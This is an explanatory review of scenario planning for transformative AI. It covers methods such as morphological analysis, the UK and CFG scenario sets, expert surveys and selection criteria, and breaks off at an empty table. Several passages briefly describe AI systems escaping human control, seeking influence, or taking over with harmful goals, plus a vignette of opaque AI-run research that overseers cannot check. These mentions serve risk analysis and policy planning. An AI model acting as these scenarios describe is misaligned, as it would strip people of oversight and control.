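# Scenario planning for transformative AI: selecting, modelling and communicating possible futures

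## Scenarios, forecasts and models of transformative AI

Scenario planning is a family of methods in which planners describe several ways events could unfold, then assess how a plan would fare in each. American military analysts developed the practice in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell took it up around 1970. More recently, researchers and governments have applied it to artificial intelligence, especially transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with introducing the term "transformative AI" in 2016. Language models largely drafted this review, and researchers at the RAND Corporation checked it. Forecasters often define transformative AI by a measurable effect, such as a tenfold acceleration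 of economic growth.

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by a system's ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A technology can exist long before it has a major effect. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Similarly, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

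A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than complaints of confusion in the field had suggested. Scenarios concern the future and forces outside the planner's control, are plausible, take the form of a story, and come in sets of real alternatives. Writers on AI sometimes publish a single scenario instead of a set. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that can be checked against later events. A formal model is a set of explicit equations or rules that turns stated assumptions into results.

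### One question treated three ways

One question for planners is whether AI will automate AI research by 2030, meaning that before the end of that year AI systems will be doing all or nearly all the work of developing new AI systems. The answer matters to them because better AI could then speed up the research that produces still better AI.

A forecaster might give a 35 percent probability that something will happen by the end of 2030, and in January 2031 anyone can check whether it did. One outcome proves little about whether the estimate was good, so forecasters earn trust over many questions, by whether the things they call 35 percent likely happen about 35 percent of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for the arrival of AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's criteria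 for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions. The median also doesn't explain how AGI would come about by that date. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) makes the same complaint about expert surveys, which record what people think but not why.

Modellers specify the mechanism by which AI might advance. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, for example, uses the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to compute how quickly AI might go from roughly human level to far above it. Across a wide range of assumptions, the step from AI that helps slightly with research to AI that can replace the researchers may take a few years rather than decades.

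A toy version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of research work instantly, while people move to the remainder and work at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. Suppose also that each year's worth of progress at the old pace adds *k* to *f*. Then *f* grows at a rate of *k*/(1 − *f*) per year, and AI does all the work after (1 − *f*₀)²/(2*k*) years, where *f*₀ is its share at the start. If *f*₀ = 0.2 at the beginning of 2027 and *k* = 0.1, this takes 3.2 years, until March 2030, and the answer to the question is yes. Without the feedback it would take 8 years. Halving *k* doubles the wait with feedback to 6.4 years, and the answer becomes no. The model can't settle the question until someone defends a value of *k*, but critics can see which number to dispute.

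A scenario writer might begin in 2028, when a company lets its AI agents choose which experiments to run and research speeds up. The company keeps this quiet because a rival is close behind. Staff who used to write code now read summaries of work they cannot fully check. A government official hears of the change from an engineer who has resigned, but has no legal power to ask for the records. In a companion scenario, the same agents also arrive in 2028 but have to wait for scarce chips, and people are still in charge of the laboratory at the end of 2030. The scenarios don't give probabilities, but they include secrecy, a rival company and a gap in legal powers, and the toy model has no variables for these. An official who reads the scenarios in 2026 could start work immediately on getting the legal power to ask for records.

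### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn began using scenarios in this way at RAND in the 1950s. According to Millett, in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the US Air Force that some sequences of events could end much better than others. The name came from the film industry, which had by then replaced "scenario" with "screenplay". In an account repeated by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the older word, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized the story rather than the forecast.

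Kahn and Anthony Wiener argued for the method in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in a passage available as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They wrote that a scenario makes analysts deal with details and dynamics they could avoid in an abstract discussion. It also shows the branching points where a critical choice changes the course of events. They responded to the criticism that scenarios may be divorced from reality by saying that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that history often looks implausible beforehand.

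Shell's planners encountered Kahn's method in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack, who led the company's scenario work through the 1970s, wrote two articles about it. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), describes an early trial in France. The team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, to produce four scenarios. These were tidy but of little use, because managers already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the grid gave them no basis for judgement.

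The planners responded by separating what was still open from what earlier events had already settled. Wack gives the example of a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days of it and Benares after about a week. For oil, the planners compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. They found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for the money. The countries that could pump more therefore had good reason to leave oil in the ground, and a supply crisis looked close to inevitable.

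In September 1972, Shell's planners showed its top managers two families of scenarios. One contained the crisis and placed it in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow appear, to show how much that assumption required. One scenario in this second family, which the planners named "three miracles", needed large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of sufficient finds at 30 percent for each region. If those chances were independent, the probability of sufficient finds in even three regions would be less than 3 percent.

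The embargo came in the autumn of 1973. By Wack's account, Shell's planners had foreseen it but expected it about two years later, and no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres had acted on the 1972 presentations in the months after them. Wack concluded that a good document was not enough and that planners had to change how each manager saw the world. Wack's second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a futurist's set of six scenarios that Wack found beautifully written and "impenetrable". Shell's 1972 package had also contained six, which Wack later thought was far too many.

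This account comes from the person who ran the programme. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, studied the company's scenario archives and found a less heroic history, in which Shell's planners also used scenarios to influence people outside the company. They took the first ones to British and American policymakers to warn of the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and used later ones to promote a future in which multinational companies led the way in overcoming any limits on resources. Wack confirms the visits to governments. A scenario can therefore inform a decision while also advancing its author's interests. This matters for AI because companies, campaigners and governments all write scenarios about it.

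### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Authors write scenarios for different purposes, and a reader who mistakes the purpose will judge the work by the wrong standard. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target chosen in advance. These three types are usually called predictive, exploratory and normative.

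Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is predictive. Cotra projected when developers would have enough computing power to match estimates of what the human brain uses, and reached a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues note that later analysts obtained dates around 2030 by using newer trend data in similar models. The reliability of a predictive scenario depends on its underlying trends, and its date can shift by twenty years when those trends change.

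In *Anticipating Impacts*, an exploratory example, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, about harm that generative AI could do to the news. They analysed 119 responses. The subject is narrower than transformative AI, and the number of people who describe a harm does not indicate how likely it is. However, the study drew on a wider range of people than most earlier studies, which had asked only specialists.

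Normative scenarios start from a desired outcome. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with existential risk from AI (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future), calls its version a "theory of victory", meaning a description of how the world avoids such a catastrophe. It suggests that a good theory of victory should keep reducing the risk rather than hold it steady. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

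### Planning when probabilities are disputed

Decision analysts call uncertainty deep when the people concerned cannot agree on how a system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. Roulette involves only ordinary uncertainty, because everyone accepts the odds. For transformative AI, there are no earlier cases from which to work out the odds, and the substitutes are unreliable. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two ideas that sound similar. In a tournament on existential risks, domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) argued for months without converging on the danger from AI.

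Convergence Analysis cites one reading of Metaculus's record on AI questions in which its users barely beat chance, and another that is more favourable. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near term, but they reject the idea that planners must agree on a date before they act. Defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling its probability; they ask whether it is plausible, would matter and would demand preparation. Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues report in *Looking back on looking forward* that environmental policymakers have also turned increasingly to scenarios to deal with uncertainty. For AI, the RAND team adds triggers for changing course, such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own.

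The opposing argument is that money and staff are limited, and a list of plausible futures does not show how to divide them. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first prevents 10 units of harm if AI automates AI research by 2030, and 1 unit otherwise. The second prevents 4 units either way. If *p* is the probability of early automation, the first programme prevents 10*p* + (1 − *p*) units on average, which exceeds 4 only when *p* is above one third. Officials who decline to estimate *p* will still pick a programme, and their choice will imply a view about *p* that nobody has examined. Convergence Analysis, which champions scenarios, accepts the main point. Itagrees that a strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most work in some and fail in others, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

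The objection is right about budgets, but it shows less about scenarios themselves, because the calculation does not need an exact probability. If all credible estimates of *p* fall on the same side of one third, the choice is the same even if forecasters disagree. If they fall on both sides, the planner has learned which forecast is worth commissioning. The calculation also needs the payoffs of 10, 1 and 4, which come from working out what each programme would do in each future and not from a forecast alone.

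### How the work on AI grew, and how it proceeds

AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers, began collecting "vignettes", short, realistic stories of how AI might develop, in 2021. In 2024 Convergence Analysis started the AI Clarity programme to make the work more systematic, focusing particularly on futures in which transformative AI arrives within ten years. By 2025 and 2026 governments and non-profit groups were also producing scenarios, including the UK government's set, the detailed narrative *AI 2027*, and *AI 2040*, which is relevant to policy choices.

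AI Clarity planned to collect published scenarios, identify the parameters on which they differ and combine those parameters into new scenarios. It also planned to gather proposed strategies and compare how each performs across the scenarios. The organisation warned that its research could be hazardous, because a detailed account of how advanced AI could arrive might show someone a faster route to it or attract investors to the race to build it.

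A full project on transformative AI goes through seven steps, though few groups carry out all of them.

1. List the uncertainties that matter most, such as how fast AI takes over research and whether companies disclose it.
2. Generate candidate futures by combining possible values. Two uncertainties with three values each give nine.
3. Select a handful to develop, since nobody can study them all.
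4. Write each one out, with actors who have reasons for what they do.
5. Model the parts that lend themselves to numbers, and check that the story's dates and quantities can all hold together.
6. Test policies in every scenario, looking for those that perform acceptably in most.
7. Present the results to the people who have to decide, or to the public.

The order is looser in practice. Shell's planners understood which uncertainties were worth studying only after they had finished a set of scenarios that no manager could use.

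## Generating candidate futures by combining uncertainties

Shell built its early scenarios for France from a grid of two uncertainties, a method many workshops still use. Morphological analysis extends this method to any number of uncertainties. Analysts list every combination of values the uncertainties can take, then remove the inconsistent ones. The UK government and a European think tank have used morphological analysis to construct AI scenarios.

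### How the method works

A planner asking whether AI will automate AI research by 2030 might choose three uncertainties. AI research could be hardly automated, partly automated or almost wholly automated by then. The companies doing it could disclose their progress or keep it secret. Chips could be scarce or plentiful. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

The planner then checks whether each pair of values could hold in the same world. If research is hardly automated, companies have no progress to hide, so "hardly automated" can't be combined with "secret". The planner may also decide that almost wholly automated research needs plentiful chips, because running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of them. Each of these two judgments removes two combinations, which leaves eight. Specialists call this step a cross-consistency assessment.

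Checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves a lot of work as the list of uncertainties grows. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values, and ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations at once. But some contradictions appear only when three values are combined, so analysts also have to check some triplets.

Finally, the planner groups the eight remaining futures. Six of them form three pairs that differ only in the supply of chips. If chip supply would not change those stories much, the planner can merge each pair and write up five candidates.

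Using only two axes, automation and disclosure, would have been much faster, and readers can keep the resulting four quadrants in mind. But in one quadrant, companies would be hiding progress they had not made. The planner would also have left out chips, or added a shortage to whichever story seemed to suit it without considering the alternative. Morphological analysis makes such choices visible, but it produces a long list of situations in 2030 without explaining how the world reached them. A future can also pass the consistency check and still be unlikely.

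### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is based on an exercise that British officials ran quickly in 2023, before the AI Safety Summit that November. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. Research and workshops produced 27 sub-uncertainties, which the officials grouped into five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

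The officials chose two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose five final scenarios that were diverse and interesting.

If each of the 27 sub-uncertainties had varied independently between two values, there would have been about 134 million combinations. Before anyone checked a combination, clustering reduced these to 32 by making the sub-uncertainties in each group vary together. On the capability axis, for example, the high end was an early form of AGI that could act in the physical world, improve itself and set its own goals, and the low end was a system that only responded to requests under human oversight. The grid therefore left out a highly capable research system that could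 not act in the physical world or set its own goals.

The officials acknowledged this problem, calling their axes an "unrealistically binary simplification", and later restored detail by scoring each finished scenario from 1 to 5. This improved the descriptions of the five scenarios but could not add futures that were missing from the grid. The officials also left out any new UK policy, so that departments could test policies against the scenarios, and deliberately avoided largely benign futures.

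The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) keeps the method but rewrites all the scenarios. In response to reviewers, officials separated worker displacement from AI use, so there are now six critical uncertainties. They also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability category. They defined the ends of each five-point scale relative to the present, so a score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. They then arranged the five scenarios along three trajectories, in which progress in AI capabilities slows, continues or takes off.

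| Set | Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
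| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The separate axis for jobs proved useful because a department can compare two scenarios and see what depends on the labour market rather than on the technology. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and organisations use it heavily in both. In Augmented Growth, the law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. The officials also added new themes to Augmented Growth to balance risks with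 opportunities.

The revision also lost some contrasts. The scales changed between the two sets, so individual scores are not strictly comparable, but the patterns are still informative. The officials' 2023 set had two scenarios with the highest capability score, one very unsafe and the other fairly safe. The 2026 set has only one, Take-Off, which has the lowest scores for both safety and cooperation. Without a second scenario at that level, readers could too easily conclude that very capable AI must escape human control.

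Something similar happened to the use of AI. In the 2023 set, the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability with low use. In the new set, use is 4 or 5 wherever capability is 3 or more. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely adopted, and that cost, law or culture could break this link. Only the older set includes a scenario in which AI is powerful but few organisations can use it.

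Five-point scales therefore solve only part of the problem with binary values. Six scales with five points each have 15,625 combinations, and a set of five scenarios includes very few of them. The officials arranged the set around capability, which let them compare different outcomes at the two lower levels but left only one scenario for the highest.

### Nine yes-or-no parameters

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and published them in July 2025. It chose morphological analysis partly because Norwegian security planners had used it successfully. The team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It set aside the rest as causes or consequences of those nine.

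Four of the nine parameters concern the technology: whether AI agents can do economically useful work, whether AI can automate AI research, whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers have "scalable alignment", a method for making AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work. Another four concern competition: whether one developer is a clear front-runner, whether the US lead over China is narrow, whether powerful models are open-weight (free for anyone to download and modify), and whether the US and China are in an escalating race. The last is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most dangerous AI development.

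The Centre gave most of these a precise threshold. AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast. A front-runner has to be at least a year ahead. Precise thresholds help analysts agree on what a "yes" means, but they treat an eleven-month lead the same as a one-month lead.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team went through pairs and triplets and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. It names four exclusions as examples:

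- no automated AI research and no scalable alignment, because misalignment matters less if AI never becomes so capable
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement
- powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse
- an escalating US–China race without automated AI research

If we apply these four rules literally, they allow five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and the race between the US and China. They also allow seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, and three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. None of the rules affects useful agents, which can still be yes or no. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. This number is an illustration and not the Centre's own figure.

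A few reasonable exclusions can also tilt the set. AI automates AI research in half of the original 512 combinations but in four fifths of those that remain (168 of 210), because two of the rules apply only to futures without automated research. The larger share doesn't mean that automated research is more likely, but anyone who groups the remaining combinations into storylines will find much more variety among futures with automated research than among those without it.

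The reasoning behind the rule about the race is particularly debatable. The Centre reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. But governments can also start a race because they expect such gains. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Without this rule, the total would rise by 42 to 252, and in each added future the race would begin before AI could automate research.

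The Centre for Future Generations gives two conflicting versions of its rule for excluding some futures with open-weight models. The written explanation excludes those without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. The notation that follows instead excludes those in which guardrails have failed, which are the ones the Centre wanted to keep. Both versions give a total of 210 futures, but the two sets differ. In one of the published endings, hackers exploit an open-weight model, which suggests that the team followed the written explanation.

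The Centre also defines a narrow US lead inconsistently, first as less than a year ahead of China and later as at least a year ahead. The rule works only with the first definition, because an American front-runner that is a year ahead of everyone cannot also be less than a year ahead of China. Outsiders can find such errors only because the Centre published its working in more detail than most scenario authors do.

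The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines, which it thought was a number readers could manage. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented on drafts, and their comments changed the content as well as the wording. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so it wrote both endings. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, the team revised another ending so that more developers had advanced AI. Some of the variety in the final set therefore came from reviewers and the news rather than from the grid. The Centre considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

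The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, for example, progress slows until a leading company stakes its future on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, and AI becomes cheap, familiar and useful. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor openly releases a similar model, and a research collective removes its safeguards.

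The Centre introduces the five scenarios using only two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Two axes are easier to follow than nine parameters, but they make only four quadrants. Some scenarios therefore have to share a quadrant or straddle two, and readers need the full stories to tell them apart.

The two organisations also made opposite choices about employment. The Centre did not make job losses a separate parameter, on the grounds that they largely depend on how autonomous AI systems are. A year later, British officials gave job displacement its own axis and wrote two scenarios with the same level of AI capability but very different effects on workers. One of those scenarios is hard to believe if capability largely determines job losses; if it doesn't, the Centre removed an important uncertainty before it built the grid. Checking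 combinations cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how the labour market works.

### An expert survey of a much larger grid

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US National Intelligence University, had already tried a much larger grid in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff, race dynamics, the actor that develops advanced AI and the strength of international governance. Each dimension had three or four conditions, which made 15,116,544 combinations. The paper gives the total number of conditions as 47, but its table and calculation both use 46.

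There were too many futures for a panel to discuss, so the researchers asked experts to rate each condition separately. They received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. On a scale of 0 to 100, a fast takeoff scored highest for impact at 88, followed by an arms race at 86 and influence-seeking behaviour by AI at 84. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years at 66, later than that at 43 and sooner at 42. The ratings for these three alternatives add up to 151 rather than 100, so we cannot read them as probabilities.

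The researchers then paired the conditions and averaged the ratings within each pair. They report 1,120 pairs after removing duplicates and contradictions, although 46 conditions form only 981 distinct pairs across different dimensions, so they probably counted some twice. An algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores into four clusters, and the researchers built a scenario from each one:

- **Balancing Act:** Countries turn inward, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive.
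- **Accelerating Change:** Technology companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** General abilities emerge from many connected AI systems rather than from a single one.
- **Emergence:** A fast takeoff occurs outside the West before 2042. The researchers assessed this as the least likely of the four but the most consequential.

Averaging is seriously flawed here because it can give two conditions an impossibly high combined likelihood. The paper's example averages the likelihoods of AGI (0.51) and a competitive takeoff (0.55) to get 0.53, but the two cannot be more likely to happen together than AGI is to happen at all. The average also does not show whether one condition makes the other more or less likely, which a consistency check is supposed to establish.

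Kilian and colleagues recognised that some of their dimensions depended on others. They told respondents to rate each condition independently, then calculated correlations between the ratings to study the connections. These correlations show which ratings tend to rise and fall together, but they are much weaker evidence about which events would cause or prevent one another. The survey is therefore more useful as a record of specialists' concerns in 2022 than as proof that these four futures cover the possibilities.

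### Generating sequences of events automatically

Morphological analysis produces a set of end states but doesn't show how events could lead to each one. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that searches for such events. The paper tests it on armed conflicts and shipping, not on AI.

An analyst first lists the actors, what each wants, and the events that could happen. Every event has preconditions and effects. In a simplified version of Shell's oil crisis scenario, for instance, exporters can impose an embargo only while they act together. The analyst also chooses the outcomes that distinguish scenarios, such as which countries are at war at the end, and sets a maximum number of events.

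The program rejects sequences in which actors do things that serve none of their aims, or in which events are unconnected. A sequence must also change something the client cares about and end in a way the client doesn't expect. The program then returns one sequence for each distinct outcome it can reach. An earlier IBM system ranked its sequences by likelihood and then grouped similar ones. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't rank theirs at all, so that familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

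The main test started from the relations between six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) on 1 January 2021, described using news data and other records. The countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes. Across these outcomes, five different pairs went to war. Three of those pairs fought between 2021 and the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) did not fight, nor did any of the remaining ten pairs.

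This is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the 15 pairs were already hostile or tense in the starting data, and all three wars came from those seven. The program mainly narrowed the seven pairs to five. The researchers also built the model after the wars, although they set its thresholds using data from 2020. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test.

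A planner who allows only short sequences of events will also miss crises that overlap. Russia's war with Ukraine and Iran's with the United States were both under way in June 2025, but the program needed seven events to put them in the same scenario.

The program automates the search, but people still have to list the possible actions. For conflicts, the researchers could base their 65 types of action on an existing classification of political events. For shipping, they had to assemble 17 types from five sources, and they left out the railway across Panama. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, Maersk moved some of its cargo by rail from January 2024, a response the program could not have generated. An analyst using the program for transformative AI would first have to list what companies, governments and AI systems might do, and the program would miss any future that depended on an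 action left off that list.

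## Choosing which futures to develop: impact, neglect and plausibility

Combining uncertainties usually produces more futures than a team has time to write up. Planners can narrow the list by comparing the futures on plausibility, global impact, decision relevance, neglectedness and difference from the other scenarios.

A future is plausible if someone can trace a chain of causes to it from the present without contradicting known facts. It can be plausible without being likely. The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did not give likelihoods, but both roughly judged probability when they removed implausible combinations.

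Global impact depends on how many people a future affects, how badly, and whether they could recover. Different kinds of harm are difficult to put on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate harms on a five-level scale whose top level covered a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and a worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Any ranking by impact therefore partly reflects the planner's values.

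Decision relevance is how much considering a future would change what someone does. CFG looked for factors that could redirect billions in investment, reshape international agreements or change the priorities of safety research. Even a terrible future has little decision relevance if nobody could prevent it or prepare for it. Decision relevance also depends on who is deciding. If the United States stopped exporting advanced chips, officials in Ottawa would need different plans from officials in Washington.

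Neglectedness is how little work a future has received relative to its importance. Difference, by contrast, depends on the other scenarios in the set. Once a team has written one story about an AI arms race, a second adds less, even if it is better than the first. CFG wrote a separate scenario only if changing one factor would alter the story's policy implications.

### Scoring two futures

Favouring neglected problems is a practice from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. They compare charitable causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In a common version, importance is the good done by solving one percent of a problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing resources by one percent, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. Multiplying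 the three gives the good done by one more dollar. That dollar is a larger percentage increase for a problem that receives little money, so neglected problems score higher if all else is equal.

A planner can adapt this to scenarios by counting studies instead of dollars. Importance becomes the probability of a future multiplied by its stakes, meaning the harm that good preparation could prevent. If returns diminish logarithmically, *n* studies of a future are worth probability × stakes × ln(1 + *n*) in total, and each study adds less than the one before. The slope of this curve gives the approximate value of one more study:

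value of one more study = probability × stakes ÷ (1 + existing studies)

The following table uses invented numbers.

| Future | Probability | Stakes | Existing studies | Value of one more study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 20 | 1.43 |
| B | 5% | 100 | 1 | 2.50 |
| B, after one more study | 5% | 100 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B, after two more studies | 5% | 100 | 3 | 1.25 |

Suppose future A is six times as likely as future B and the stakes are the same, but B is neglected enough to make up for its lower probability. The next two studies should then be about B. After those, B will no longer be neglected enough, and the planner should return to A.

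The result depends heavily on B's estimated probability of 5 percent. Below about 2.9 percent, A comes first from the start. The slope also overstates the value of B's next study, because the curve flattens quickly when there are few studies. With the full logarithm, the next study is worth 1.40 for A and 2.03 for B, and the order reverses at about 3.4 percent. Few people can reliably tell a 5 percent chance from a 2 percent chance of something that has never happened.

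A future may also be neglected because it is implausible. Specialists who conclude that an idea cannot work seldom publish that conclusion, so a small number of studies is some evidence that a future is improbable. A planner who lowers the probability of B from 5 to 2 percent for this reason should choose A. But there may also be few studies because the idea is new, falls between two academic fields, or is hard to turn into a story. Before counting a future as neglected, a planner should therefore ask specialists why they have not studied it.

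The formula also leaves out overlap between futures and decision relevance. If a study of B is only half as likely as a study of A to change anyone's plans, B's score falls from 2.50 to 1.25, and A ranks higher. The logarithmic curve is also an assumption. A single study on a subject that nobody else follows may go unread, in which case the second or third could be worth more than the first.

### How three projects chose

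Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", especially those for which governments have not prepared. A scenario can be neglected in this sense even if researchers have studied it extensively. Researchers have written about sudden AI takeovers for decades, so another takeover scenario would score low on neglect if planners counted studies, but it might rank near the top if they counted government contingency plans.

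The RAND team also warns planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, arguing that preparations for an inconvenient scenario are often useful in easier ones. This is true of some preparations, such as hiring officials who understand AI, but less true of others. A legal power to shut down data centres in an emergency would do little for an accountant who loses work to a moderately capable AI system.

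The British experts voted instead for a diverse and informative set. The Government Office for Science left largely favourable futures out of its 2023 scenarios because departments were supposed to use the scenarios to test policies, not because it considered such futures implausible. Most of the experts it consulted thought that governments would have to act to secure the benefits of AI and limit the risks. Since the scenarios contained no new UK policy, a favourable one would have assumed that the policies being tested would succeed.

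This reasoning is sound for policies that reduce harm, but a department cannot use a set of difficult futures to test whether a strict rule would give up large benefits, because few of the scenarios contain any. The officials partly made up for this by publishing a separate, high-level vision of a positive future. They suggested that governments choose the future they want and work backwards to a plan, which planners call backcasting.

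CFG put decision relevance ahead of plausibility. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, even though it considered them plausible. It also gave no likelihoods, so that readers would concentrate on the decisions leading to each outcome. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they may mislead readers into thinking misuse is the expected result, because readers see powerful open-weight models only in stories about misuse and without probabilities.

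### Which risk scenarios researchers find likely

Surveys offer a partial check on whether a neglected future is plausible. In 2021, 75 of the 135 researchers invited completed the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They imagined that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divided the probability among five well-known scenarios and "other scenarios". Three of the five involved AI systems with harmful goals gaining control of the future, one involved war and one involved deliberate misuse.

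The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent. Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians don't show that respondents agreed the scenarios were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

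"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. Some respondents described the futures they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. This is the best evidence from the survey that researchers had neglected futures they took seriously. However, "other" is a collection of futures, whereas each listed option was a single scenario. If it contained ten equally likely scenarios, each would have a probability of only 2 percent. At least a few of the futures respondents described were also variations on the five listed scenarios.

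The survey team chose the five scenarios because they were the most prominent, which doesn't mean that researchers found them the most convincing. In one of them, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to take control. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for this scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to expect another catastrophe first, but the result shows that a scenario can stay prominent after specialists have become less worried about it.

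Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a larger survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated categories of risk, such as cyberattacks and weapons, rather than complete scenarios. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity and the experts' mean probability that each would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions.

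| Risk | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|
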